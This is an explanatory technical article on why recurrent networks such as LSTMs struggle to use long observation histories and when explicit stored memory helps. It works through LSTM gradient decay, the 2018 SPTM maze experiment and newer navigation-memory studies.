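# Why recurrent networks such as LSTMs struggle to use very long observation histories, and when explicit stored memory does better

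## Two ways for an agent to remember what it has seen

An agent is a program, such as a robot's controller or a video game player, that receives observations and chooses actions. Most agents see only part of their surroundings at any moment, so they need memory. One common form is a recurrent neural network, which carries a fixed-size set of numbers, called its recurrent state, from each time step to the next and updates it as observations arrive. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the best-known recurrent network, the LSTM. The alternative is stored memory, also called explicit memory, in which the agent keeps past observations, or features of them, as separate entries and looks them up later.

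The robot in *Mobility VLA* (Chiang, Xu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) shows why the choice matters. The team steered it with a gamepad through an 836-square-metre office and recorded a tour of about 16 minutes, or 948 frames at one per second. Months later they gave it requests in the same office, starting at least 20 metres from the goal. In one, a person holds a plastic bin and asks, "Where should I return this?" The answer is a shelf that the robot can't currently see but that appears in the tour. An LSTM would have to compress all 948 frames into its state before anyone asked the question. An agent with a stored memory can keep the frames and search them after the question is asked, though it then has to find the right one.

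### Partial observability

Researchers describe such a problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the world has a hidden state $s_t$. At each step the agent gets an observation $o_t$ whose probability depends on that state, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward. The observation history is everything the agent has observed so far in the episode, in order, including any footage it received beforehand.

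A single image can be ambiguous. Suppose the robot reaches junctions that look identical in two buildings, but the tour passed the shelf on the left in one building and on the right in the other. The correct turn differs, so no rule that maps only the current frame to an action can succeed in both. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) notes that an agent must in general condition on all its past observations and actions to act optimally.

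How much an agent loses by having no memory depends on the problem. In *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022), the best policy without any memory came within 20% of the best policy with full history on 60% of the test problems. But the same paper cites a maze by Littman (1994) as proof that the loss from having no memory can be arbitrarily large.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, as *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) notes, so an agent cannot look up an action for each one. With only ten distinguishable images, there would be $10^{948}$ possible tours of 948 frames. Agents therefore act on a summary of the history. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026)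 writes this summary as $m_t = f(h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions, and the policy as $\pi(a_t \mid m_t)$.

When the world has finitely many states and the agent knows its probabilities, a perfect summary of fixed size exists. This is the belief vector, which lists the probability of each hidden state given the history. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, start from the standard result that it suffices for optimal decisions and obeys a recursion:

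$$b_t(s') \;\propto\; P(o_t \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s)$$

The agent updates its old beliefs using the transition probabilities for its last action, then weights each state by how likely the new observation is in that state. It can then discard the observation. A fixed-size memory can therefore be enough in principle, but the vector needs one entry for every possible state of the world. For the office robot, a state includes the layout of the building and the position of every shelf, and no network could list all the layouts. A recurrent network instead learns a much smaller state, which usually loses some of the information.

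### The LSTM, equation by equation

At step $t$ an LSTM receives an input $x_t$, for a robot usually features of the current image, along with its own previous output $h_{t-1}$. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, give the standard equations. Without the optional "peephole" connections, which let the gates read the cell directly, they are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
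i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
z_t &= \tanh(W_z x_t + R_z h_{t-1} + b_z) && \text{candidate}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t && \text{cell value}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{output}
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. Training sets the weights $W$, $R$ and $b$.

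The candidate is the new content that could enter the cell, and the input gate sets how much of it does. The forget gate multiplies each value already in the cell by a number between 0, which erases it, and 1, which keeps it. The output gate sets how much of the cell appears in $h_t$, which feeds both the layers that choose the action and, at the next step, the gates. Together, $c_t$ and $h_t$ form the recurrent state. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) describes $h$ as a fast state that changes completely at every step and $c$ as a slow state that can keep part of its old value.

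Expanding the cell equation from $c_0 = 0$ shows what is left of an early observation at a later step $T$:

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s\Big) \odot i_t \odot z_t$$

Whatever the network stores at step $t$ is multiplied by the forget gate at every later step. The 1997 design had no forget gate, which is equivalent to setting $f = 1$ at every step. Gers and colleagues added the gate in 2000 so that the network could reset itself. Greff and colleagues changed one component at a time in 5,400 experimental runs on speech, handwriting and music, and found that the forget gate and the output $\tanh$ were the most critical components.

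### Training, and why long sequences get cut

Nothing in the equations determines which facts are worth keeping. That comes from training, normally by backpropagation through time. Tallec and Ollivier (2017), in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, describe the method as unfolding the network so that each time step becomes one layer of a very deep network, then passing the error backwards through the layers. If $s_t$ now stands for the recurrent state, $F$ for its update rule and $\ell_t$ for the error at step $t$, the backward pass computes

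$$\delta_t = \delta_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}(x_{t+1}, s_t) + \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial s_t}$$

Here $\delta_t$ measures how a small change to the state at step $t$ would alter the total error from then on. Suppose the robot turns the wrong way at step 949 because its state contains no trace of a shelf from frame 100. Training can use this mistake to change how the network handles frame 100 if the error signal passes back through this chain of $\delta$s without fading.

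To compute this chain, the computer has to keep the inputs and activations of every step until the backward pass, so memory use grows with the length of the sequence. Each weight update also has to wait for a pass over the whole sequence. Practitioners therefore cut the sequence into segments of $L$ steps and drop the term with $\delta_{t+1}$ at each cut. This method is called truncated backpropagation. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the current standard for recurrent networks in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The recurrent state usually passes across the cut, but the error signal does not. With segments of 50 steps, the length Tallec and Ollivier used for an LSTM on English text, frame 100 falls in the second segment and step 949 in the nineteenth.

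The state survives truncation, so it may still contain information about the distant past, and the network can learn to use it, as Tallec and Ollivier acknowledge in a footnote. But truncation removes any direct training signal for storing information that will be useful many segments later.

Truncated backpropagation can also push learning in the wrong direction. In their toy problem, one parameter has a helpful effect that arrives early and a larger harmful effect that arrives late. Both effects arrive in full within 23 steps, but training still diverged with segments of 100 steps and converged only at 200.

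In *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026) design a network for the limiting case, in which the error travels back only one step. They argue that if later mistakes cannot improve how the network writes to memory, the writing rule should be fixed in advance and the network should mainly learn to read from memory. Their network achieved near-perfect success in a maze task with a delayed reward.

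### Stored memory: write, find, use

A stored memory involves three operations: writing observations, retrieving them and using what was retrieved. In *RAVEN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a robot saves each frame with its position, the time and an embedding, which is a vector from a pretrained network that places similar content close together. The system then retrieves frames by searching by text, image, place or time and returning the $K$ best matches. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, inspects these frames, searches again if they are not enough, and outputs an answer or a location. An ordinary path planner drives the robot to that location.

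Each operation can fail by itself. *Spatial Memory by Agents, for Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested memories that robots had to build before receiving the questions. One of them, ReMEmbR, stores captions along with the observer's position. It scored 61.64 out of 100 on open questions about a scene but 1.01 on locating objects of a given category. A better search could not recover a chair's position from this memory, because the system stored where the robot was when it saw the chair, not where the chair was.

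Chiang and colleagues' robot failed at a different stage, before it started driving. It picked the right frame from the tour video in 80 to 85% of trials for three kinds of request, and in 40% for small objects. Whenever it picked a correct frame, it reached the goal. The team suspects that the video's limited resolution caused the trouble with small objects, which would mean the fault was in what the memory stored rather than in how the robot searched it.

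Attention, the operation at the heart of transformers, is another way to read. Each entry $i$ has a key $k_i$, which serves as its address, and a value $v_i$, which is its content. The current situation produces a query $q$, and the result is an average of all values, weighted by how well each key matches (with $d$ the length of the vectors):

$$r = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

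During training, the error signal can reach any entry directly, without passing through the steps in between. But this only works for entries within the model's window, the maximum input it accepts at once. When Chiang and colleagues ran their tests in June 2024, the full tour was too long for GPT-4V and GPT-4o, which could take only one frame every five seconds. Gemini 1.5 Pro could take all 948 frames. When it was also limited to one frame every five seconds, its success rate on requests that included a picture fell from 90% to 60%.

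A recurrent network can also read its memory by matching a query to keys, without storing separate entries. *xLSTM* (Beck, Pöppel et al., 2024) replaces the LSTM's scalar cell values with a matrix and adds the product of a value and a key, $v_t k_t^\top$, to it at each step. This matrix is a form of fast weights, a recurrent state that links keys to values. A query retrieves a value from it much as in attention, but all the pairs share the same fixed set of numbers and can interfere with one another.

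### How the costs grow

An LSTM with 512 cells carries 1,024 numbers, 512 each for $c$ and $h$, whether it has seen ten frames or a million. Storing one 512-number embedding per frame takes 485,376 numbers by the end of the office tour, and the images themselves take far more. For an episode of $T$ steps in which the agent consults its memory at every step, the growth looks like this:

| Kind of memory | Size after $T$ steps | Work at step $T$ | Work over the episode |
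|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state | constant | constant | proportional to $T$ |
| Attention over the whole history | proportional to $T$ | proportional to $T$ | proportional to $T^2$ |
| Attention over the last $W$ steps | at most $W$ entries | at most proportional to $W$ | at most proportional to $T \times W$ |
| Stored entries with an index, reading $K$ of them | proportional to $T$ | a search that grows more slowly than $T$, plus $K$ reads | less than proportional to $T^2$ |

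These figures are for running the agent. Training a recurrent network by full backpropagation through time also takes memory proportional to $T$, while truncated backpropagation takes memory proportional to the segment length.

The speed of an agent that consults a long stored history depends heavily on how often it has to read that history. When Chiang and colleagues asked Gemini for every movement directly, they had to upload the whole tour each time. Each step took about 26 seconds, and the robot never reached its goal. In their actual system, the model reads the tour once, for 10 to 30 seconds, to choose a goal frame. The robot then follows a stored graph that links nearby frames, at 0.19 seconds per step. Part of this gap was due to the software of the time. The tour made up about 99.9% of the input, and Chiang and colleagues note that caching it would speed up the reading considerably.

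An agent can also search its memory with little computation. Savinov, Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2018), in *Semi-parametric Topological Memory for Navigation*, compute each embedding once and first search the entries near the agent's last known position. They search the entire memory only if that fails.

An agent may answer just as well when it reads only part of what it has seen. Hu and colleagues compared RAVEN with a model that received the whole video, on simulated household episodes. Across all episodes, which averaged about 1,800 frames, the whole-video model scored slightly higher, at 38.2% against 35.1%. On the ten longest, of about 3,000 frames, RAVEN scored 32.2% against 28.2% while retrieving 7.4% of the entries. Ten episodes is a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if irrelevant frames make answering harder.

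However, a small store does not guarantee quick answers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the memories that Claude Opus 5 designed averaged 4.31 MiB and took 14.74 seconds per question, while a system called FARM-4B used 67.77 MiB and answered in 5.98 seconds. FARM-4B handled only three of the five kinds of question, so the comparison is rough.

### Three questions to ask of any experiment

A low score shows that an agent with memory failed, and leaves the reason open. It helps to ask three things:

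1. Could the memory hold the information?
2. Was it trained to keep it?
3. Did the agent use it?

An experiment can show whether a recurrent network fails because its state is too small or because of how it was trained. If the network fails when trained on short segments but succeeds with the same number of cells when trained on longer ones, its state was already large enough. A stored memory that saves every frame mostly avoids both problems, as long as the frames show what matters. However, the agent still has to retrieve the right entry, and it may never do so.

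Answering the third question requires altering the memory and checking whether behaviour changes. Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?*, did this with a vision-language model that answered questions about routes through simulated houses, using a graph of the rooms and objects along each route as its memory. When they gave the model the graph as text, accuracy on questions about when things were seen rose by 30.1 points, so the graph did contain the information. They also passed the same graph through a standard encoder, which averages the nodes into one vector and lets the model consult individual nodes only after its last layer. With this encoder, overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, which is within noise.

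They then gave the model both the text and an improved version of the encoded graph, and replaced the graph with one from a different episode. Only 12 of 800 answers changed, and simply repeating the evaluation changed 9 to 12. Replacing the text instead lowered the score by 16.4 points, so the model was answering from the text even though its input included a usable graph.

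## Five minutes of maze footage: the 2018 navigation experiment

In 2018 Savinov and colleagues gave several agents a recording of a walk through an unfamiliar maze, then a picture of a goal somewhere in it. An agent that stored the recorded frames reached the goal in every trial. An agent with an LSTM, given the same footage, reached it in 22% of trials. Savinov and colleagues took this as a sign that standard LSTM memory cannot efficiently use such a long recording. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the two agents also differed in many other ways, so memory may explain only part of it.

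The mazes came from a simulator based on the video game Doom. A person wandered through each one for about five minutes, or 10,500 simulation steps. The recording contained only images, not the person's actions or how far they moved. An agent received this recording, then started at a new position with a picture of the goal and had 5,000 steps (2.4 minutes) to get there. Each of the seven test mazes had four goals, marked by special objects that looked the same in every maze. Agents attempted each goal six times from each of four starting positions, for 96 trials per maze and 672 in all. They had trained in a different maze.

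The team named its design semi-parametric topological memory (SPTM). The memory is topological because it stores which places connect to which, without distances or coordinates, and semi-parametric because it combines stored frames with trained networks.

### From footage to a route

SPTM relies on a retrieval network, $R$, that estimates whether two views come from nearby moments. The team trained it on recordings of a randomly moving agent, counting two views as close if they were at most 20 steps apart and distant if they were at least 100 steps apart. A random walker cannot get far in 20 steps, so closeness in time stands in for closeness in space, and nobody has to label the pairs by hand. $R$ uses ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, to turn each view into 512 numbers, and a small network to compare the two results.

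For a new maze, SPTM keeps every fourth frame of the footage, about 2,600 in total, and makes each one a node in a graph. It links nodes $i$ and $j$ if

$$|i-j| = 1 \quad\text{or}\quad \operatorname*{median}_{-10 \le w \le 10} R(o_{i+w},\, o_{j+w}) > s_{\text{shortcut}}$$

The first condition links consecutive frames into a chain that follows the person's route. The second adds "visual shortcuts" between frames recorded at different times in the same place. Two corridors can look alike, so the median is used to ensure that a shortcut is created only if most of the surrounding frames match as well. The team set the threshold so that each graph got 2,000 shortcuts, and allowed none between frames that were close together in the recording.

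Suppose the person passed a junction in the first minute and again in the fourth. A shortcut connects these two frames in a single step, replacing a route through three minutes of wandering. In Val-3, a validation maze, shortcuts cut the average path to the goal from 990 steps to 155. These must be steps between stored frames, because in an unbroken chain of 10,500 frames the average distance to any point is at least 2,625. The person took four simulation steps between stored frames, so the average route shrank from about 3,960 simulation steps to about 620.

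The agent finds its way by repeating four operations:

1. It looks for the stored frame that best matches its current view, starting near its last position.
2. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, gives the route from that frame to the one that best matches the goal picture.
3. The agent chooses a waypoint. This is the furthest frame on the route, up to seven nodes ahead, for which $R$ gives a score above 0.95.
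4. A second network, $L$, takes the current view and the waypoint's frame and outputs probabilities for seven actions, such as moving forward or turning left.

The team trained $L$ on random walks too. Given two views up to 20 steps apart, it learned to predict the action the walker took at the first. The second view is evidence of that action. If it shows what used to be on the left, the walker probably turned left. This signal gets noisier as the gap grows, so $L$ works only over short distances and depends on the graph for longer ones.

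Both networks only compare pairs of views, and the graph stores everything specific to the maze, so neither network has to learn the layout of a new maze.

### The scores

Savinov and colleagues compared SPTM with four agents they trained by reinforcement learning. Two goal-agnostic agents never received the goal picture and could find the goal only by chance, while two goal-seeking agents did receive the picture. In each pair, one agent was feedforward, with no memory beyond the last four frames, and the other had an LSTM.

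During training, the maze contained 1,000 invisible beacons worth one point each, which rewarded the agents for exploring. Goal-seeking agents also earned 800 points for reaching the goal. The goal-seeking LSTM's training followed the structure of the test. It explored for 10,000 steps without a goal, then had 5,000 steps with a picture of the goal, and its state was not reset in between. In the test, the human footage replaced the exploration stage.

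| Agent | Average success | Range across the seven mazes |
|---|---|---|
| SPTM | 100% | 100% in each |
| Goal-agnostic LSTM | 33.9% | 18–53% |
| Goal-seeking feedforward | 24.9% | 18–30% |
| Goal-agnostic feedforward | 24.7% | 20–32% |
| Goal-seeking LSTM | 22% | 4–34% |

The comparison between the two feedforward agents may be the most revealing. Adding a picture of the goal raised success by only 0.2 points, even though an agent needs no memory to walk towards an object that is already in view. Reinforcement learning had apparently not taught the agent to use the picture in new mazes. If the goal-seeking LSTM had the same problem, it would have failed even with a perfect memory of the footage.

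The LSTM that never received a goal performed best of the four baselines. Its memory may have helped it avoid exploring the same areas twice, though it beat the goal-agnostic feedforward agent in only four of the seven mazes. The goal-seeking LSTM also beat its feedforward counterpart in four mazes and lost in three, and the average difference of 2.9 points is small enough to be noise. Savinov and colleagues suggest that accidental similarities between the training and test mazes may explain much of the baselines' ranking.

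### What SPTM needed besides the frames

The team explained SPTM's advantage by noting that it stores all the information it receives. But agents that stored the same footage did much worse when the team changed how they used it. These are the success rates on the three validation mazes:

| Version | Val-1 | Val-2 | Val-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SPTM | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Localisation from each frame separately | 95% | 87% | 52% |
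| No visual shortcuts | 85% | 55% | 50% |
| Recorded actions in place of $L$, no shortcuts | 45% | 36% | 30% |
| Pixel comparison in place of $R$ | 10% | 8% | 7% |

The last row shows that stored footage helps little without good retrieval. For this row, the team replaced $R$ with a direct comparison of small grey images. The agent had the same footage and planner, but most of its shortcuts connected places that were far apart. In the test mazes, its success rate was lower than every baseline's average, including those of the agents without memory.

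Removing shortcuts hurt performance less, because the agent could still follow the person's path to the goal. On Val-3, following that path would have used about four-fifths of the 5,000 steps on average, which partly explains why half the trials failed.

In the version with recorded actions, the agent also received the action the person took at each moment of the walk. It repeated these actions, or their opposites when it had to go backwards, and took random actions 10% of the time to avoid getting stuck. Once it drifted off the recorded path, the recorded actions no longer fitted its position. *MemTransfer* (2026) found a similar weakness in newer agents that remember demonstrations. Changing the starting position hurt agents that kept full recordings more than agents that kept a summary of the scene.

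Storing more frames did not help SPTM either. With the other settings fixed, keeping every frame instead of every fourth lowered success rates on the validation mazes to 76, 47 and 73%. The team recovered most of the loss by also adjusting the number of shortcuts and the smoothing. These settings had to be tuned together, which the team did on the validation mazes before the final test.

SPTM's performance also depended on the wall textures, which varied in the main experiments and made places easier to tell apart. When the team made most walls look the same and retrained both networks, SPTM scored 98, 76 and 75% in three of the test mazes. These scores were still far above the baselines' scores in the original mazes, but a stored frame is less useful when many places match it.

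SPTM was more robust to a change in who recorded the footage. In the same three mazes, the team let the best reinforcement-learning agent explore repeatedly until it had found all the goals, then gave the recording to SPTM, which scored 91 to 94%. The agent's footage therefore contained what a navigator needed, even though the baselines could not use such footage.

### What else differed between the agents

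Savinov and colleagues explain the LSTM's failure as a failure of memory, saying that recurrent networks struggle to store long sequences and that 10,000 steps is too many for them. But several other differences could have produced the same score.

| | SPTM | Goal-seeking LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Learning signal | labels from random walks | reward |
| Image processing | ResNet-18 | two convolutional layers |
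| Input | two colour images, 160 × 120 pixels | four grey images, 84 × 84 pixels |
| Route planning | Dijkstra's algorithm | must emerge from training |
| Source of the footage in training | none needed | the agent's own exploration |

The learning signal affected much of the rest of the comparison. Every pair of views gave $R$ or $L$ a correct answer to learn from, while the LSTM had to work out from points which of its thousands of actions had been useful. To the team's knowledge, nobody had trained a network as large as ResNet-18 from scratch by reinforcement learning alone, so the baselines had much weaker vision. They also used grey images, because they had performed better with those than with colour.

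SPTM's networks may also have been trained on more steps. The stated schedule was 10,000 random steps for every 50 training updates, and the two networks received 3 million updates between them, which makes 600 million steps if each network had its own data. Each baseline was trained on 80 million action steps, or 320 million simulation steps. At 15,000 simulation steps per episode, the goal-seeking LSTM would have been trained on about 21,000 episodes of the full task.

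All that training took place in a single maze layout, which the team varied only in its textures and goal positions to make 400 versions. Sharing one layout was a much bigger problem for the LSTM than for SPTM. A network that always trains in the same corridors can learn them in its weights, and then it only needs the goal's position from the exploration stage. The test required it to extract a new layout from footage, which it had no need to learn in training. In SPTM, $R$ and $L$ only had to compare nearby views, a skill that carries over to other mazes.

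The goal-seeking LSTM resembled an agent by Mirowski and colleagues (2017) that had performed much better. Savinov and colleagues explain the difference mainly by noting that the earlier agent was trained and tested in the same environment. They also point to the 800-point reward for reaching the goal, which made learning unstable. Mirowski and colleagues had capped rewards to deal with this problem, but a cap here would have made the goal worth about as much as a single beacon, so the agents would have ignored it. Even in the training mazes, the goal-seeking agents did not always do better than the goal-agnostic ones.

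The training method may also have prevented the LSTM from learning to connect the footage with the reward. The team used A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm that normally updates a network after short stretches of play, which is a form of truncated backpropagation. Savinov and colleagues do not give the length of these stretches. If they were short, the update from a wrong turn 3,000 steps into the search could not directly change how the LSTM stored a corridor during exploration.

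### How long was the sequence for the LSTM?

The figure of 10,000 steps may overstate what the LSTM had to process. All the agents repeated each action four times, so during training the LSTM received a new input only every fourth simulation step, or 2,500 inputs over 10,000 steps of exploration. The paper does not specify the rate at which the LSTM received the human footage. At the training rate, it would have received about 2,600 inputs, roughly the number of frames that SPTM stored. If it received all 10,500 frames, consecutive inputs were only a quarter as far apart in time as in training, and that mismatch would have handicapped it.

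The difference matters because the forget gate multiplies the stored value at every input. With a gate fixed at 0.999, about 7% of a value remains after 2,625 inputs, but only 0.003% after 10,500. Even the shorter sequence is long by the standards of robotics, where researchers still often train recurrent networks on 100 steps or fewer.

Limited capacity alone is unlikely to explain the LSTM's difficulty, since describing a maze's corridors and four goal positions takes far fewer bits than the video of them. Recurrent networks can also learn layouts under other conditions. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) reports that a second agent could take shortcuts when it started with the final LSTM state of an agent that had already made the trip.

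### The missing control

An obvious way to test whether the LSTM used the footage is to withhold it, by running the same trained agent on the same trials with an empty state. Neither the paper nor its supplement includes this test, and the team did not swap or erase the state in any other way.

The score of 22% is hard to interpret without a baseline in which the agent starts with an empty state. If the agent also scored 22% that way, the footage had no effect. If it scored 10%, the LSTM did get something useful from the footage, and its main weakness lay elsewhere, perhaps in its vision or planning. The agent could even have scored higher without the footage, because human wandering may look quite different from the agent's own exploration and could have pushed the LSTM's state outside the range it reached in training.

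The feedforward agent is a poor substitute for this control. It lacks both the footage and any memory of the trial itself, and an LSTM could benefit from one of these and be hurt by the other. The results show only that this LSTM, after this training, did not navigate well in new mazes after receiving the footage. This is a narrower conclusion than the team drew, and it leaves open at which point the LSTM failed.

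### Newer comparisons: footage before the task

In *Kinaema*, Sariyildiz, Weinzaepfel and colleagues (2025) study a similar situation, in which a robot sees part of a building before it receives a goal picture. Kinaema is a recurrent network whose state consists of 20 long vectors, which a small transformer updates at each step. Their poster includes the control that was missing in 2018, comparing agents with and without the earlier footage, using both Kinaema and a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. They report that Kinaema's memory lets the agent navigate to goals it saw before the episode began, and that it is most useful when the goal is more than 15 metres from the start.

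In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Supervising Recurrent Vision Transformers from Bottlenecked Context*, Weinzaepfel, Wolf and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of training from that of capacity by keeping Kinaema's architecture and changing how it was trained. They first trained a "teacher", a transformer with access to every past frame, which had to compress those frames into 20 vectors before it received the question. They then trained the recurrent network, which they call Chimera, to reproduce these vectors at several points along each sequence, in addition to doing the task. This trains the network directly on what to keep, instead of leaving it to learn this from errors that come much later.

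The task was to look at a picture and estimate where the scene lies relative to the robot's current position. The robot had images and measurements of its own movement. This table gives the share of estimates within 1 metre and 10 degrees in unseen buildings:

| Model | Numbers in its memory | After 200 frames | After 800 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 3,100 | 12% | 4% |
| xLSTM | 2,359,300 | 8% | 5% |
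| Kinaema | 61,400 | 21% | 10% |
| Chimera | 61,400 | 38% | 22% |
| Teacher | all frames, then 61,400 | 44% | 16% |

Chimera did better than Kinaema with a state of the same size, so a state of that size can support better results than Kinaema achieved. xLSTM's state held almost 40 times as many numbers, yet xLSTM did worse than both. Part of Chimera's gain may come from training on longer sequences, of up to 200 frames compared with at most 100 for Kinaema. But Kinaema could not simply be trained on longer sequences, since its training diverged when they ran up to 400 frames. The gain also depends on how much precision the task requires. With a tolerance of 2 metres and 90 degrees, Chimera led by only 65% to 63% after 200 frames, but by 48% to 37% after 800.

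An ordinary transformer without the 20-vector bottleneck kept every frame separate, which gave much better precision at familiar sequence lengths, but it could not use a much longer history. On a separate set of buildings, it scored 59% after 200 frames, while the teacher scored 28%. The transformer had trained on at most 400 frames, and after 800 it scored 6%, compared with 16% for the teacher.

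The design of the recurrent unit can also matter. Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025) modified it to remember spatial layouts better. According to their project page, *RNNs can capture time, but can they capture space?*, the modified network's navigation success was 23.5% higher than that of LSTMs and GRUs, 29.6% higher than that of an agent with an explicit map, and 105% higher than that of an agent given a stack of recent frames. If all three figures use the same average, even the standard recurrent networks had about 5% higher success than the agent with the map.

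### Newer comparisons: memory during the task

Researchers who favour stored memory have worked on having agents read less of it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that agents explore inefficiently when they base decisions on all past observations, including those irrelevant to the goal. Their system, *MemoNav*, therefore discards less useful entries from its short-term memory and adds one node that summarises the whole scene. It outperformed earlier methods when an agent had to reach several goals in turn.

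The agent in *Explore with Long-term Memory* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores its position, an image and a text description at each step. Before deciding where to go, a vision-language model writes its own search query and receives the closest matches from these records. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for correct movements and for correct answers about what it has seen. The paper's benchmark, LMEE-Bench, tests both exploration and recall, which makes it harder for an agent to score well by exploring efficiently without remembering what it saw.

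Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *JanusVLN*, argue for compact memory instead. Their agent follows written directions through scanned buildings it has never visited. They object that agents with stored frames must reprocess their whole history at every step, and that text maps lose spatial detail. On the R2R-CE benchmark, JanusVLN succeeded in 60.5% of episodes. StreamVLN, which the paper classes among methods that store past frames, reached 56.9%, and MapNav, which builds a text map, reached 39.7%.

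However, JanusVLN uses a stored memory of limited size rather than a recurrent state. It keeps the keys and values that two image encoders computed for the first 8 frames and the latest 48, and discards those for all frames in between. The stored entries remain separate, and the agent reads them by attention.

Much of JanusVLN's advantage seems to come from an encoder that had learned 3D geometry from other data. In tests without extra navigation data, removing the "spatial memory" lowered the success rate from 52.8% to 47.0%. The scores are identical to those of a version without the 3D encoder, so this test removed the agent's geometric information along with its memory. Replacing the 3D encoder with an ordinary image encoder gave a success rate of at most 47.9%.

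The length of the history mattered less. Success was 50.5% with 8 cached frames, 52.8% with 48 and 52.3% with 64, so the benchmark does little to test long-term memory. The stronger argument for caching is speed. With 32 frames, each step took 149 milliseconds with caching, compared with 1,549 when the 3D encoder reprocessed all the frames, and success was about the same.

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *NavTTT*, tested a recurrent state on the same benchmark. They added small networks to a vision-language model and updated the networks' weights with a gradient step after each decision, a method called test-time training. The updated weights carry information from earlier frames, and the model also receives up to seven past frames directly. NavTTT succeeded in 66.7% of episodes, 6.2 percentage points more than JanusVLN.

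This does not show that fast weights beat cached frames. Even without its fast weights, NavTTT scored 62.4%, above JanusVLN's 60.5%. It used a newer vision-language model and was also given its own position as input. When Luo and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that JanusVLN is based on, NavTTT scored 57.3%, 3.2 points below JanusVLN. However, JanusVLN had the 3D encoder and more than three times as much additional training data.

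Luo and colleagues also ran a test much closer to the one missing from the 2018 experiment. They froze the trained agent's fast weights at their starting values, so it could no longer write anything about the current building into them. Success fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, a loss of 61 episodes out of 1,839. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the loss was 0.9 points. The agent was therefore using what it had written, but most of its successes did not depend on it. On a second benchmark, RxR-CE, the loss was only 2.3 points with the newer model and 1.3 with the older one, even though the routes are longer.

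## Remembering one signal down a long corridor

The 2018 experiment required vision, planning and exploration as well as memory, so it could not show why the LSTM failed. The T-maze removes most of these complications. An agent sees a signal at one end of a corridor, walks to the other end, and turns left or right according to the signal. It only has to remember one bit, which fits in even a very small recurrent state, so if an LSTM fails here, the cause is almost certainly its training.

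Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, define a "passive" version, where the agent sees the signal without having to search for it. In an episode of $T$ steps, the agent should move right $T-1$ times and then turn. It loses $1/(T-1)$ points for each step it is behind schedule and gains one point for reaching the correct goal. A perfect agent scores 1, while an agent without memory can average 0.5 by walking to the end and guessing. Because the penalties are immediate, walking should be easy to learn, and the hard part is recalling the signal.

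### How the signal fades

In an LSTM, a small change to the cell value $c_{t-1}$ affects $c_t$ in two ways. It passes directly through the forget gate, and it also changes the output $h_{t-1}$, which feeds the gates and the candidate at the next step:

$$\frac{d c_t}{d c_{t-1}} = \underbrace{\operatorname{diag}(f_t)}_{\text{direct path}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial h_{t-1}}{\partial c_{t-1}}}_{\text{path through the output}}$$

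Along the direct path, the effect of a cell's value at step 1 on its value at step $T$ is the product of the forget gates in between:

$$\left.\frac{d c_T}{d c_1}\right|_{\text{direct}} = \prod_{t=2}^{T} f_t$$

This product determines both how much of the signal reaches the junction and how much of the error there gets back to the step where the network stored the signal. A network that forgets quickly therefore gets little of the error it needs to learn to retain the signal.

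If the gate has the same value $f$ at every step, a fraction $f^n$ remains after $n$ steps. The gate is a sigmoid, so the network can only bring it close to 1 by feeding the sigmoid a large number:

| Forget gate | Input to the sigmoid | Steps until half is left | Left after 1,000 steps | Left after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.731 | 1.0 | 2 | 10⁻¹³⁶ | effectively 0 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 69 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
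| 0.999 | 6.9 | 693 | 37% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 6,931 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.99993 | 9.6 | 10,000 | 93% | 50% |

The first row corresponds to a forget-gate bias of 1, a common starting value. In the last row, even a small drop in the sigmoid's input, from 9.6 to 8.6, leaves only about 16% of the signal after 10,000 steps.

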